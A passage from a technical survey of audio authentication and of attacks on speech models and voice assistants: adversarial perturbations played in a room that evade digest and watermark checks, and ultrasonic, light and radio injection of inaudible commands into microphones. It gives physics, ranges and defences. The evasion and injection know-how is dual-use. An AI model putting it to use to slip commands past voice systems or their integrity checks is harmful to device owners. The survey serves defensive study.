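A digest's tolerance is an advantage when the defender wants to recognise a recording they already have. Knospe's *Privacy-enhanced Perceptual Hashing of Audio Data* suggests using audio hashes to identify telephone spam that callers replay from a recording. The hash is supposed to match despite small differences between two calls.

Amazon also uses fingerprints to keep advertisements from waking its Alexa devices. A device ignores sound that matches the fingerprint of a known advertisement. Esposito's detector likewise rejects audio that matches, whereas AuthentiCall accepts it.

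With fingerprint matching, a small perturbation also works against the attacker. If an attacker hides a faint command in an advertisement that Amazon has already fingerprinted, the sound will probably still match, and the device will ignore the command along with the rest of the advertisement. But the method only works for recordings on the list, so it misses a command hidden in a new song or a universal perturbation played over live speech.

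### Later designs and what their signatures cover

AuthentiCall needs a data connection between the two phones during the call. Several later designs instead protect recordings that people download and repost, so the digest has to accompany the recording or be available online.

SpeechVerifier hides the fingerprint in the speech as a watermark, an added signal that carries data and is meant to be inaudible. *MERKLESPEECH* (Ono, 2026) uses a watermark to point to a signed record in an online repository. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes a complete digital signature into the sound. *BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) returns to telephone calls and adds evidence that people can check after the call.

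| Design | What the reference covers | Changes it is meant to accept |
|---|---|---|
| AuthentiCall | Each second of speech | Transcoding in the telephone network |
| SpeechVerifier | The whole utterance | Compression, resampling, noise suppression |
| MerkleSpeech, attribution check | The identity of the publisher | Resampling, band-pass filtering, moderate noise |
| MerkleSpeech, integrity check | Each two-second chunk | None that alters the fingerprint |
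| Asymmetric Phase Coding, default mode | A message chosen by the signer | Compression, resampling, filtering, cropping |
| Asymmetric Phase Coding, content-bound mode | The message and a low-frequency feature of the audio | Those that leave the feature nearly the same |
| BVI | Each frame of a call, 50 per second | Transcoding and lost data |

#### SpeechVerifier

SpeechVerifier starts from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that turns speech into a sequence of vectors. Comparing these vectors directly did not reliably separate harmless changes from malicious ones, because their similarity scores overlapped. For example, changing "do not" to "do" in a 20-second speech left the similarity above 99%.

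The system averages the vectors over windows that roughly correspond to speech sounds, words and phrases, and combines the results into one fingerprint of, for example, 256 bits. Training moves the fingerprints of a recording and its compressed copies closer together, and those of edited copies further away. To check a recording, the system computes a new fingerprint from the audio, reads the original one from the watermark, and counts the bits that differ.

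This arrangement only works if the fingerprint tolerates the watermark, because the system computes the first fingerprint before adding the watermark and the second one afterwards, and the two must match. The designers therefore can't make the fingerprint respond to every faint addition, though it may still respond to adversarial perturbations.

The match also shows only that the audio and its watermark belong together. An attacker who can run the embedding software might perturb the speech, compute a new fingerprint and embed it. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that matches the publisher's public key.

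#### MerkleSpeech

Ono uses such a signature. His system divides a recording into two-second chunks, computes a 256-bit fingerprint of each, and hashes every fingerprint with SHA-256. It then combines these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. Signing the root commits the publisher to every chunk. Someone who has a single chunk from an hour-long recording needs only 11 other hashes to check it against the signed root.

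The software runs two checks on each chunk. To pass the attribution check, the software must recover the watermark and find the validly signed record it points to. To pass the integrity check, the chunk's fingerprint must also match the one under the signed root. If a chunk passes the first check but fails the second, something has changed since publication. An excerpt spliced into another speech can still pass, so a listener can see which parts of a recording came from the publisher.

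The integrity check allows no differing bits, because the record contains only a SHA-256 hash of each fingerprint. If one of the fingerprint's 256 bits flips, the hash changes completely, so comparing hashes doesn't show how many bits changed. If a perturbation gives each bit an independent 1% chance of flipping, the probability that none of them flips is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the check would detect the perturbation in about 92% of chunks.

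That is much better than AuthentiCall's digest would do, but ordinary compression can flip a bit just as easily. Ono allows for this by describing the check as one that flags any modification after publication. On a social network that re-encodes every recording, a failed integrity check is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The attribution check survives more processing, but it doesn't examine the speech, so a perturbed chunk passes as long as its watermark is readable. Ono proposes a more tolerant fingerprint as future work, but it would again be unclear how small a change that fingerprint could detect.

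#### Signatures written into the sound

Yang and colleagues put the signature itself in the watermark, so a receiver with the public key can check it offline. They tested the method on 1,905 ten-second clips of read speech. The signature was still valid in 99.7% of clips after MP3 compression and in 98.3% after Ogg Vorbis compression. No clip passed if it was unsigned or checked with the wrong key.

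In the default mode, the signature covers a short message, such as the publisher's name, not the sound around it. Yang and colleagues say that a successful check shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it. An attacker can add a perturbation to the speech, and the check will still succeed if the signature remains readable. The signature usually survives MP3 compression, so it would probably survive a quiet perturbation too.

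The watermark is a larger change than many attacks. The signal-to-noise ratio between the original clip and the watermark was 21.4 dB, so the watermark had about seven times the energy of the −30 dB perturbation in the waveform example. If a receiver subtracted the unsigned original from the received signal, most of the difference would be the watermark.

An optional content-bound mode also signs a "secure sketch" of an audio feature. This is extra data that lets the verifier recover the original feature exactly from a slightly altered version, but not from a very different one. The signature can therefore cover an exact value even though the received audio gives only an approximate one, which solves the problem that Ono's integrity check has with compression.

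Yang and colleagues tested this mode by transplanting signatures from one recording into another. The mode rejected every transplant, even into the most similar of 5,607 clips, which is good evidence that it can tell different recordings apart. A perturbed recording is harder to detect because it is far more similar to the original than any other clip in a collection would be. The feature also comes from the low frequencies, so a perturbation that lies entirely above them doesn't change it.

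#### BVI

BVI is meant for situations such as an unexpected call from someone who claims to work for the recipient's bank. The bank's phone system uses a signature to prove that it holds a credential for that call. It then sends digests of its outgoing audio, and the recipient's phone compares them with digests of what it receives, as in AuthentiCall. BVI measures the energy in 17 frequency bands every 20 milliseconds and produces 16 bits per frame, or 800 bits per second.

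When the call ends, the bank's system combines all the digests in a Merkle tree and records the root on a public blockchain. If there is a dispute and someone has kept a recording, a third party can compute the recording's digests and check them against the root. Neither the audio nor the digests have to be public, and the blockchain entry does not grow with the length of the call.

The way BVI counts errors also makes small perturbations harder to detect. The phone accepts a frame if the share of differing bits is below a threshold, then calculates the fraction of recent frames it accepted. If the threshold allowed four differing bits out of 16, a frame with four errors would count the same as a frame with none. A perturbation that stayed within the limit in every frame would never lower the score, however long it lasted. Adding up the errors over the whole window of recent frames would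 at least include these small errors in the score.

Pothapala and colleagues tested the digest by splicing other audio into synthetic speech-like sound. In the replaced parts, 48% to 50% of the digest bits changed, almost the same as in AuthentiCall. The test detected all splices, including those that made up only 2% of a session, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Those rates are high for everyday use. Even if the 1% applied to whole calls, one honest call in a hundred would cause an alarm.

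The paper describes its results as an upper bound because the sound was continuously voiced and didn't pass through a real telephone gateway. Real speech contains pauses, in which neighbouring bands can have nearly equal energy. Small errors may then flip more bits and force the designers to choose a more tolerant threshold.

Pothapala and colleagues also point out that no digest comparison can detect synthetic speech played by a phone system with a valid credential. The recipient gets exactly the audio that the system sent, so all the digests match. They leave this case to a separate synthetic-speech detector, whose accuracy they did not measure.

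### Tests with edits and tests with perturbations

The detection rates for these digests come from tests in which someone replaced, removed or inserted audio, so they don't show how many bits an adversarial perturbation would flip. The 48% in AuthentiCall is an average for replaced speech, and BVI's figures are for splices. Yang and colleagues' transplants put a signature into a completely different recording. Ono assumes an attacker who edits and re-encodes audio without inside knowledge of the watermark, and lists adaptive attacks as a limitation.

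SpeechVerifier counts a change as malicious if it alters the meaning of the speech or the identity of the speaker, such as splicing, deletion or voice conversion. It counts compression and noise suppression as harmless because they alter neither. To a human listener, an adversarial perturbation also alters neither, so training a fingerprint with this definition does not specifically make it sensitive to such perturbations.

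Even a faint perturbation might change SpeechVerifier's fingerprint more than expected, because SpeechVerifier computes it with a neural network, and a perturbation that misleads one speech network can disturb another. AuthentiCall computes its grid with a fixed calculation, so results for one system wouldn't necessarily hold for the other.

Two experiments would settle much of this. The first would take perturbations that already work against a speech model, add them to calls after the sender computes the digest, and count how many digest bits flip on several kinds of connection. The second would repeat the attack with a penalty for changing the digest, and record how much louder the perturbation must be to work again. If it barely has to be louder, a threshold chosen to tolerate transcoding will let the attack through.

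## Why a perturbation added before capture passes the comparison

Waveform and digest comparisons both assume that the attacker adds the perturbation after the defender takes the reference. If the attacker instead plays the perturbation in the room, the microphone records it with the speech, so the reference contains it too. Subtracting the reference from the received signal then removes the perturbation along with the speech.

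### A worked example with three samples

Let *C* be the capture stage (the microphone, amplifier and converter that turn sound into samples), and let *T* be everything that happens to the samples on their way to the listener. When a perturbation *d* plays in the room at the same time as a person's speech *s*, the reference is *C*(*s* + *d*) and the received signal is *T*(*C*(*s* + *d*)), so the two differ only by the effect of *T*.

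Suppose that *C* records perfectly and that the transmission copies every sample exactly, apart from one later change *e*:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, *s* | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| Perturbation in the room, *d* | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Reference, *C*(*s* + *d*) | 103 | −42 | 61 |
| Later change, *e* | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Received signal | 103 | −37 | 61 |
| Residual (received minus reference) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

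The residual equals *e* and does not include *d*. If the attacker had added the same *d* to the samples after capture, the reference would have been 100, −40 and 60. The listener would have received the same three numbers, but the residual would have been 3, 3 and 1, which is *d* + *e*. So the same received audio can pass or fail the comparison, depending on where the defender took the reference.

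Making the perturbation louder doesn't change this. With a *d* of 300, −200 and 100, the residual would still be 0, 5 and 0.

A codec makes the cancellation only slightly less exact. In the earlier example, the fitted filter left a residual at −20 dB, and a perturbation at −30 dB added after the reference point raised the residual's energy by 10%. If the reference contains the perturbation and the codec distorts it as it does the speech, only a hundredth of the perturbation's energy remains in the residual, raising the residual's energy by 0.1%. The reference also has 0.1% more energy, so the ratio of residual to reference energy stays the same.

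Noise suppression in a call application can make the perturbation appear in the residual. If *T* removes *d*, the received signal is close to *s*, and subtracting the reference leaves −*d*. The comparison would then flag a call in which the perturbation never reached the listener. Removing the hum of a fan would leave the same kind of residual.

Comparing digests also misses a perturbation added before capture. In AuthentiCall, the sender's phone computes its digest from what the microphone picked up, so a perturbation in the room affects both phones' digests, and the number of differing bits stays in the range for an ordinary call. A digital signature over *C*(*s* + *d*) is valid too.

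All of this can happen with a working microphone. *Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) gives the output of a sensor under attack as *k* · *f*(*S* + *S*′), where *S* is the genuine input, *S*′ the attacker's input, *f* the sensor's response and *k* a constant. The sensor converts the sum and cannot separate the two inputs. The survey covers signals that an attacker injects directly into the sensor. It leaves out an attacker who changes the pressure in a room by switching the ventilation on or off. A pressure sensor in that room correctly reports the altered pressure.

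Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) make the same distinction in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They exclude audible sound aimed at a microphone because they assume the measured quantity is trustworthy. A perturbation played in the room breaks that assumption. A trusted capture stage, which records faithfully and which the attacker can't alter, will record the perturbation too.

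### Natural scenes that produce the same recordings

Instead of subtracting the signals, a defender could compare spectrograms or train a neural network on pairs of recordings. A more general argument covers these tests too.

An attacker might play a perturbation that resembles birdsong, as Li and colleagues' did, while a person speaks. In another room, a phone's birdsong ringtone might happen to make exactly the same sound while the same person says the same words. The air pressure at the microphone would be the same in both rooms, so *C* and *T* would produce the same reference and the same received signal. If *C* and *T* add random noise, they produce any given pair of recordings with the same probability in both rooms. A test that flags 90% of recordings from the attacked room would therefore also flag 90% of recordings from the room with the phone.

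*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves a version of this for systems such as power grids and water networks, whose operators look for attacks in sensor readings. An attack is undetectable if some normal condition of the system would have produced the same readings.

They also separate attacks on the readings from attacks on the physical system. A static monitor uses a model of how the readings depend on the system's state at one moment, and its residual is the part of the readings that no state could produce. An attack on the physical system always leaves this residual at zero, because the altered state is still a possible state. This is the same cancellation as in the three samples.

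A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system normally changes over time, so it can detect many attacks on the physical system. For example, it could detect that a water tank is emptying faster than its pipes allow. Sound in a room follows no such strict law, since people start talking and phones ring without warning, so the defender has to rely on statistical knowledge of which sounds are common.

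Playing a test signal doesn't solve the problem either. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that in a linear system, a monitor's own test signals don't reduce the set of undetectable attacks. In the two-room example, a tone played by the defender would add the same sound to both recordings.

The limit on any test can be stated as a formula. Let *P* be the probability distribution of recordings from natural scenes and *Q* the distribution of recordings from attacked ones. The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An alarm is one such event, so

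hit rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where the hit rate is the share of attacked recordings that the test flags. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this bound to detectors of AI-written essays, but it holds for any kind of data.

The best test on both the reference and the received signal is no better than the best test on the reference alone. *T* is the same process whether or not *d* is in the reference, so anyone who has the reference and knows how *T* behaves could simulate a received signal with the right statistics. A test would have the same error rates with this simulated signal as with the real one.

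Further processing can't raise the limit either, because under the data processing inequality, no operation on a signal can add information about its origin. A detector can tell attacked scenes from natural ones only by using knowledge of what natural sound is like.

### Which insertion points each reference covers

The same reasoning gives a rule for any path. Number the stages of the path and let *x*ᵢ be the signal after stage *i*:

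*x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ₋₁) + *a*ᵢ

*F*ᵢ is what stage *i* ordinarily does to the sound, and *a*ᵢ is whatever an attacker adds there. Suppose the defender takes the reference, *x*ₘ, after stage *m*, and the listener receives the signal, *x*ₙ, after stage *n*. The received signal then depends only on *x*ₘ, the stages after *m*, and the additions made there. Earlier additions affect *x*ₙ only through *x*ₘ, so the reference already contains their effect. A comparison can therefore detect only what enters between the reference point and the point of reception.

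A perturbation is detectable only if it enters on this stretch and is large enough to stand out from the channel's own errors. The reference also needs protection on its way to the defender, because if an attacker can add the same *d* to both signals, *d* cancels in the comparison wherever the reference point is.

The earliest point at which a digital reference can be taken is directly after the analog-to-digital converter. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes placing a chip there that would sign the data from a camera or microphone with a key unique to the device.

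Signing in software happens later. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files, can run as an ordinary application. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that such an application signs whatever data it receives and can't check that the data came from the device's sensor. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications claim only that a checker can detect whether, after signing, someone tampered with the record or changed certain bits of the file.

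For prerecorded sound, the reference can also be a master, the stored original from which all copies derive. The table applies the rule to these three reference points:

| Where the perturbation enters | Reference: master recording | Reference: samples leaving the converter | Reference: samples that an application signs or sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the studio, before the master exists | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
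| In a copy of the master, before playback | In the residual | Cancels | Cancels |
| In the room | In the residual | Cancels | Cancels |
| Inside the microphone | In the residual | Cancels | Cancels |
| In the device's software, before the application | In the residual | In the residual | Cancels |
| On the network or in storage | In the residual | In the residual | In the residual |

The master column applies only when the sound in the room is a known recording, such as a radio programme or music from a smart speaker, because live speech has no master.

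Comparing a received signal with a master recording reveals a perturbation only if the master was made before the perturbation was added. Suppose someone hides a command in a released song and posts the altered copy online. The record company can subtract its master from that copy to isolate the hidden command. But if an advertising agency hides a command in a jingle before delivering it to a broadcaster, the broadcaster stores the altered file as its master, and every later transmission of the jingle will match it.

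For this reason, a master is useful only if it comes from an honest party rather than the attacker. Even an honest record company may supply an altered master if it received an altered mix from a compromised studio.

A signature on the master doesn't prove that the master is clean. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, point out that validated provenance doesn't prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A signer can also add a C2PA record to an existing file, so a valid signature may have been added after the recording session. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, note that a signed history can be valid and still omit the disputed event. The agency could sign its jingle with its own key, and the signature would correctly identify the agency.

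The rule also applies to paths with two microphones. In Liu and colleagues' attack on a Google Assistant through a Zoom call, a reference from the speaker's computer would lack the perturbation, so comparing it with the assistant's recording would reveal the perturbation. A reference from the assistant's own microphone would already contain it.

### Searching for the perturbation in the recording

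The perturbation *d* cancels out of the residual but remains in the recordings, so it still affects the speech model. A defender might therefore find it by examining the audio directly. For example, the noises that Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues computed probably differ from ordinary room sound in ways a detector could learn.

The argument about the two rooms doesn't rule this out. It implies equal alarm rates only for natural scenes that sound like the attacked one, and such scenes may be extremely rare. A test can exploit their rarity, but it doesn't need a comparison to do so. The reference does help slightly, because a codec may blur traces of the perturbation that are clear in the reference.

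How well such a test can work depends on the distance between the distributions of natural and attacked recordings. At a distance of 0.2, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of attacks. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on AI-generated content, therefore overstates what a gap guarantees. It argues that real and generated images can always be told apart if there is a definite gap between their distributions.

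*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) expresses the limit as the probability that a detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and when the distance between the distributions of AI and human text is below 0.2, even the best possible detector stays under 0.7. For perturbed audio, the distance from ordinary audio would depend on the attacker, who can reduce it by imitating common sounds.

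Natural sound also varies from place to place, which makes a low false positive rate harder to guarantee for everyone. In Garland's example, a university caps every student's false positive rate at 1%, and the writing most similar to AI text is at a distance of 0.05 from it. A detector can then catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. The numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation would apply to a voice assistant that has to keep false alarms below 1% in every household, including one with birds and noisy appliances.

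More recordings help if the attacker keeps using the same kind of perturbation. Garland cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection at a distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about 400 at a distance of 0.05. That result assumes that the defender knows both distributions, and it is of little use against an attacker who needs only one command to unlock a door.

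### Taking the reference closer to the source

Moving the reference point closer to the source lets a comparison detect perturbations over more of the signal's path. Suppose the main microphone is a metre from a speaker's mouth and a second one, clipped to her collar, is 5 cm from it. The attacker's loudspeaker is about equally far from both microphones. In open air, a sound's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so the voice has 20 times the amplitude at the collar (26 dB louder), while the perturbation is about equally loud at both.

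A perturbation 5 dB below the voice at the main microphone is then 31 dB below it at the collar. If the defender scales the collar recording so that its voice level matches the main recording's, then subtracts it from the main recording, about 95% of the perturbation's amplitude remains. Room echoes would also leave some of the voice in the residual.

The gain is real, but the residual now contains every sound that didn't come from the speaker, including a television or another person talking. The defender learns that there was another sound in the room, but not whether anyone meant it to deceive the model.

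It would be simpler to give the speech model the collar recording, just as it would be simpler to give it a clean copy of a file. In Li and colleagues' test with one volunteer, the attack already failed in 18 of 50 trials when the perturbation was 15 dB below the voice. At 31 dB below, it would probably fail far more often, unless the attacker turned up the volume and risked being noticed.

The reference could even come from the speaker's body. *VoxAnchor* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses radar to measure the vibrations of a speaker's throat and checks whether they fit the recorded words. Sound from a loudspeaker doesn't produce matching throat vibrations, so a perturbation in the room would affect the audio but not this reference.

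Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reach the radar, and they don't consider an attacker who replaces both signals with another matching pair. They tested edited, spliced, replayed and synthetic speech, so their results don't show whether throat vibrations are a precise enough reference to detect a quiet perturbation that doesn't change the words a human hears.

### What the room does to the perturbation

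An attacker who plays a perturbation in a room can't control exactly what reaches the microphone. *ClearMask* (2025) says adversarial audio often fails in the physical world because reverberation easily disrupts weak perturbations. Attacks that survive are often louder. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) says people can typically hear over-the-air attacks.

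These obstacles protect some systems, but an attacker can prepare for them, as Li and colleagues did with measured room responses. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses the same technique, with 615 responses, to make perturbations that protect people's speech from unwanted transcription.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test with 100 utterances from three speakers. The researchers played altered versions through a loudspeaker, recorded them on smartphones and gave the recordings to a speech recogniser. The recogniser got 78.23% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played and recorded the same way.

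The paper calls this an initial validation. All recordings took place indoors, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. The loudspeaker played the speech and the alteration together, so the test provides little evidence about adding a perturbation to live speech. The test does show that room acoustics don't necessarily stop an attack that only has to garble the transcription.

Room acoustics alter the perturbation but don't help the comparison detect it. If *g* is the room's effect on the perturbation, the microphone picks up *s* + *g* ∗ *d*. The reference is *C*(*s* + *g* ∗ *d*) and the received signal is *T*(*C*(*s* + *g* ∗ *d*)), so the altered perturbation cancels just as the original would have. The attack fails if the room weakens the perturbation too much, and a person nearby may notice it if the attacker makes it louder, but it doesn't appear in the residual in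 either case.

Some attacks use room effects as the perturbation. *ClearMask* describes one called AdvReverb, which misleads a model by adding reverberation, rather than noise, to speech. A real room could produce the same echoes without an attacker.

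## Signals injected into the microphone itself

A microphone is designed to turn audible sound into a voltage, but ultrasound, light and radio waves can change that voltage too, so the microphone can record speech that nobody in the room could hear. An attacker who uses one of these for signal injection can therefore send a command in plain words, without computing a perturbation that hides in other sounds. The converter digitises this false speech together with any real speech, so a reference taken at the converter already contains it.

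### How ultrasound becomes speech

People hear frequencies up to about 20 kHz. In a typical microphone circuit, sound moves a thin membrane, which produces a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range, and a converter samples the result. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got past this filter with ultrasound because the microphone turned part of it into audible frequencies before the signal reached the filter.

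In an ideal microphone, the output is proportional to the input. In a real one, it deviates slightly:

output = *a*₁*v* + *a*₂*v*²

Here *v* is the incoming signal, *a*₁ is the ordinary gain, and *a*₂ is a much smaller number that describes the non-linearity. The first term only makes each frequency louder or quieter, while the squared term creates new frequencies.

Suppose the strength of an ultrasonic tone rises and falls with a speech signal *m*, as in AM radio:

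*v* = *V* · (1 + *m*) · cos(2π*ft*)

*V* is the tone's amplitude and *f* its frequency. All the energy in *v* lies close to *f*, so people hear nothing. Because cos²(*x*) equals ½ + ½cos(2*x*), squaring *v* produces one part near 2*f* and one part at low frequencies. The filter removes the first part, along with the original tone. What remains is

*a*₂*V*² · (½ + *m* + ½*m*²)

The constant ½ makes no sound, *m* is the attacker's speech, and ½*m*² is distortion.

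Zhang and colleagues checked this with a 2 kHz signal carried on a 20 kHz tone. The transmitted sound had components at 18, 20 and 22 kHz, so squaring should produce a tone at the difference between neighbouring components, 2 kHz. They found this tone in the output of both types of microphone they tested. They measured it before any separate amplifier, so the microphones themselves were non-linear.

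A non-linearity this small doesn't matter in normal use, but it can still leave a microphone vulnerable. Suppose ordinary speech has an amplitude of 1 at the microphone, with *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0.0001. The speech's own squared term is then 80 dB below the speech, too quiet for a listener to notice. But for an ultrasonic tone with 100 times the amplitude of the speech, *a*₂*V*² equals 1, and the false speech comes out as loud as a real voice.

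The square also limits the attacker's range. In open air, doubling the distance halves *V*, which reduces the false speech to a quarter of its amplitude, while a real voice would fall only to half. The attacker can compensate with more power, but only up to a point. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that when the ultrasound is strong, non-linearities in the attacker's loudspeaker and in the air make the command audible.

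### Devices and distances

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. With inaudible commands, they made Siri start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode through Google Now, and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. Their attack worked from at most 1.75 m away, according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen. In a parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal report that their attack succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 m and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 m. By 2019, the DolphinAttack group had extended the range of its attack to 19.8 m.

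Light reaches much further and needs no squared term. *Light Commands* (2020) describes using light whose brightness follows the speech to inject commands from more than 100 m away, and through clear glass windows, into devices that use Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Facebook's Portal. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on sensors, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that the light causes heating inside the microphone, which causes movement that produces a voltage.

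Xiao and colleagues give the range of the same attack as only 25 m. The original paper is the better source for its longest distance, but that maximum doesn't show how many devices responded there. The attacker also needs a clear view of the microphone and a steady aim, which usually requires a fixed mount at long range.

The first attacks of this kind used radio. The wire between a microphone and its amplifier carries only about a thousandth of a volt and can act as an antenna. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, injected tones, speech and music into consumer devices from 1 to 2 m away, using a transmitter of less than 100 milliwatts. Interference Technology's *new security risk affects sensors in cardiac devices consumer electronics* describes how they replaced the sound of a Skype webcam session with a recorded reading of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*. They also fooled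 an automated banking line with false touch-tones.

Researchers later sent voice commands to smartphones by radio through the headphone cable, and through the mains supply while the phone was charging. The radio attack needed a field close to the human safety limit, so it is less practical than the small transmitter in *Ghost Talk* might suggest.

Manufacturers have had several years to respond to these demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless treat the ultrasonic attack as needing no knowledge of the particular microphone, because non-linearity is common in microphones and "cannot be eliminated". They add that manufacturers mostly test sensors with the signals they are meant to measure, and that datasheets don't document these unintended responses.

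Their evidence comes from published attacks, not from tests of phones and speakers now on sale. It gives good reason to expect that current microphones still respond to ultrasound to some degree, but not that the 2017 commands still work on them. The response can be too weak to exploit. In the original tests, the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the inaudible commands, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a design that suppresses ultrasound. Software can also reject a command the microphone has picked up. Xiao and colleagues note that replayed commands injected by ultrasound don't easily pass modern speaker verification, although newer attacks shape the injected signal to exploit weaknesses in the recognition model.

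### Which component each attack exploits

To defend against an attack, an engineer has to know where it enters the circuit. In another paper titled *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) describe a sensor as a chain of components, much like the numbered stages of the signal path, and assume an attacker can inject a signal at any of them. They divide every attack into two kinds of step. Injection steps get a signal into the chain, either at the transducer (the part that turns the physical quantity into a voltage) or after it. Shaping steps use a flaw in a later component to turn that signal into the output the attacker wants.

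Xiao and colleagues classify attacks by the type of energy instead. They call ultrasound "out-of-range" because it is sound at a frequency the microphone shouldn't record, and light and radio "cross-field" because a microphone shouldn't respond to them at all. The table combines the two schemes. The distances come from Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's survey, except the one for light, which comes from *Light Commands*.

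| Attack | Where it enters | What turns it into audible-band sound | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Membrane | Non-linearity of the microphone and amplifier | 19.8 m |
| Light | Membrane | Heating that moves the membrane | Over 100 m |
| Radio | Wiring before the amplifier | Non-linearity of the amplifier | 4 m |
| Interference through the mains | Power supply | Non-linearity of the amplifier | 10 m |

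The analog-to-digital converter can also move an injected signal into the audible band. If an incoming frequency is more than half the sampling rate, its samples look the same as those of a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. Foo Kune and colleagues showed that this can make a radio signal audible even without a non-linear amplifier.

Yan and colleagues argue that the scheme can predict attacks. *Ghost Talk* combined radio injection with a non-linear amplifier in 2013, and in 2015 other researchers disrupted drones by playing sound at their gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Replacing the radio step in the first attack with the acoustic step from the second gives the ultrasonic attack on microphones, which appeared in 2017. The example is weak evidence of predictive power, because finding this route afterwards is much easier than finding it in advance. But it does show why blocking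 a shared step is worthwhile, since a more linear amplifier would weaken both the radio attack and the part of the ultrasonic attack that takes place in the amplifier.

### Whether a microphone's voltage can be authenticated

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen say that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A sender can sign a digital message with a secret key, but not the air pressure that reaches a microphone. The membrane moves in response to any force on it, and the amplifier strengthens any voltage at its input.

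Adding cryptography further along the path doesn't change this. Even if a single chip contains both the sensor and the converter and encrypts its output, the false signal enters before the encryption. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that acoustic attacks have worked on motion sensors built as digital chips of this kind.

*Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) makes the same argument about actuators, which turn electrical signals into movement. The motor in a smart lock can't authenticate its input, so an injected signal will turn it. But the paper is about detecting such attacks, which suggests that some defence is still possible.

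The claim concerns only the conversion of sound into voltage. If a person's voice and an ultrasonic signal produced exactly the same voltage, no later circuit could tell them apart. In practice, an attack may leave distortion in the voltage, and the device may have other ways of noticing the ultrasound. The claim is therefore correct about one voltage considered alone but too strong about whole devices, which can rule out particular methods of injection even though they can't prove that a sound was real.

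### Shielding and filtering

The simplest defence is to keep the interfering signal out. Foo Kune and colleagues found that a metal shield reduced injected radio signals by 40 dB, even with large gaps in it. A low-pass filter in a Bluetooth headset did the same. Differential inputs, which respond only to the difference between two wires and so cancel interference that reaches both equally, achieved up to 30 dB. To offset a 40 dB reduction made before the signal reaches the amplifier, an attacker needs 10,000 times the power. The researchers still concluded that these techniques "ameliorate but do not eliminate" the problem.

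A non-linear component makes the false speech proportional to *V*², so a cover that weakens incoming ultrasound by 20 dB weakens the resulting speech by 40 dB. But the cover can't seal the microphone, because it has to let ordinary sound through. An opaque barrier in front of the membrane would help against light if sound could pass around it.

To prevent the attack, a filter has to act before the non-linear component. A low-pass filter after the amplifier removes the ultrasonic tone but leaves the false speech, which by then is at the same frequencies as a real voice. Ultrasound has to be blocked at the membrane or the opening in front of it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that don't respond to ultrasound.

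Yan and colleagues add that a good filter in the wrong place can make the attack harder to detect, because it removes the high-frequency tone that would have revealed it. The defender is then left with the distortion term, ½*m*². A square is never negative, so this term rises and falls with the loudness of the speech and puts energy at very low frequencies, where a real voice has little. One proposed detector looks for this energy below 50 Hz. Yan and colleagues think such traces "may not be easily erased" by an attacker, but this is not guaranteed.

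### Measuring the interference and subtracting it

A device can also measure the interference separately and subtract it instead of blocking it. *Ghost Talk* proposes an extra antenna or wire that picks up the radio signal but no sound. An adaptive filter, like those used for echo cancellation, estimates how the interference appears in the microphone signal and removes it. The filter needs time to adjust when an attack begins, so the start of the injected signal gets through.

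The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the speech, just as he doesn't for a universal perturbation whose waveform he knows in advance. Here he measures the waveform during the attack.

One difficulty is that the amplifier squares the radio signal, and a filter that only scales and delays the reference can't reproduce the result. *Transduction Shield* (2021) offers a way around this, with a matched dummy circuit that has the same weaknesses as the sensor but doesn't respond to what the sensor measures. The square-law formula shows why that would help a microphone. Let *s* be the voltage from real speech and *r* the radio signal on the wire. After the low-pass filter, the two circuits produce approximately

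microphone: *a*₁*s* + *a*₂*r*²
dummy: *a*₂*r*²

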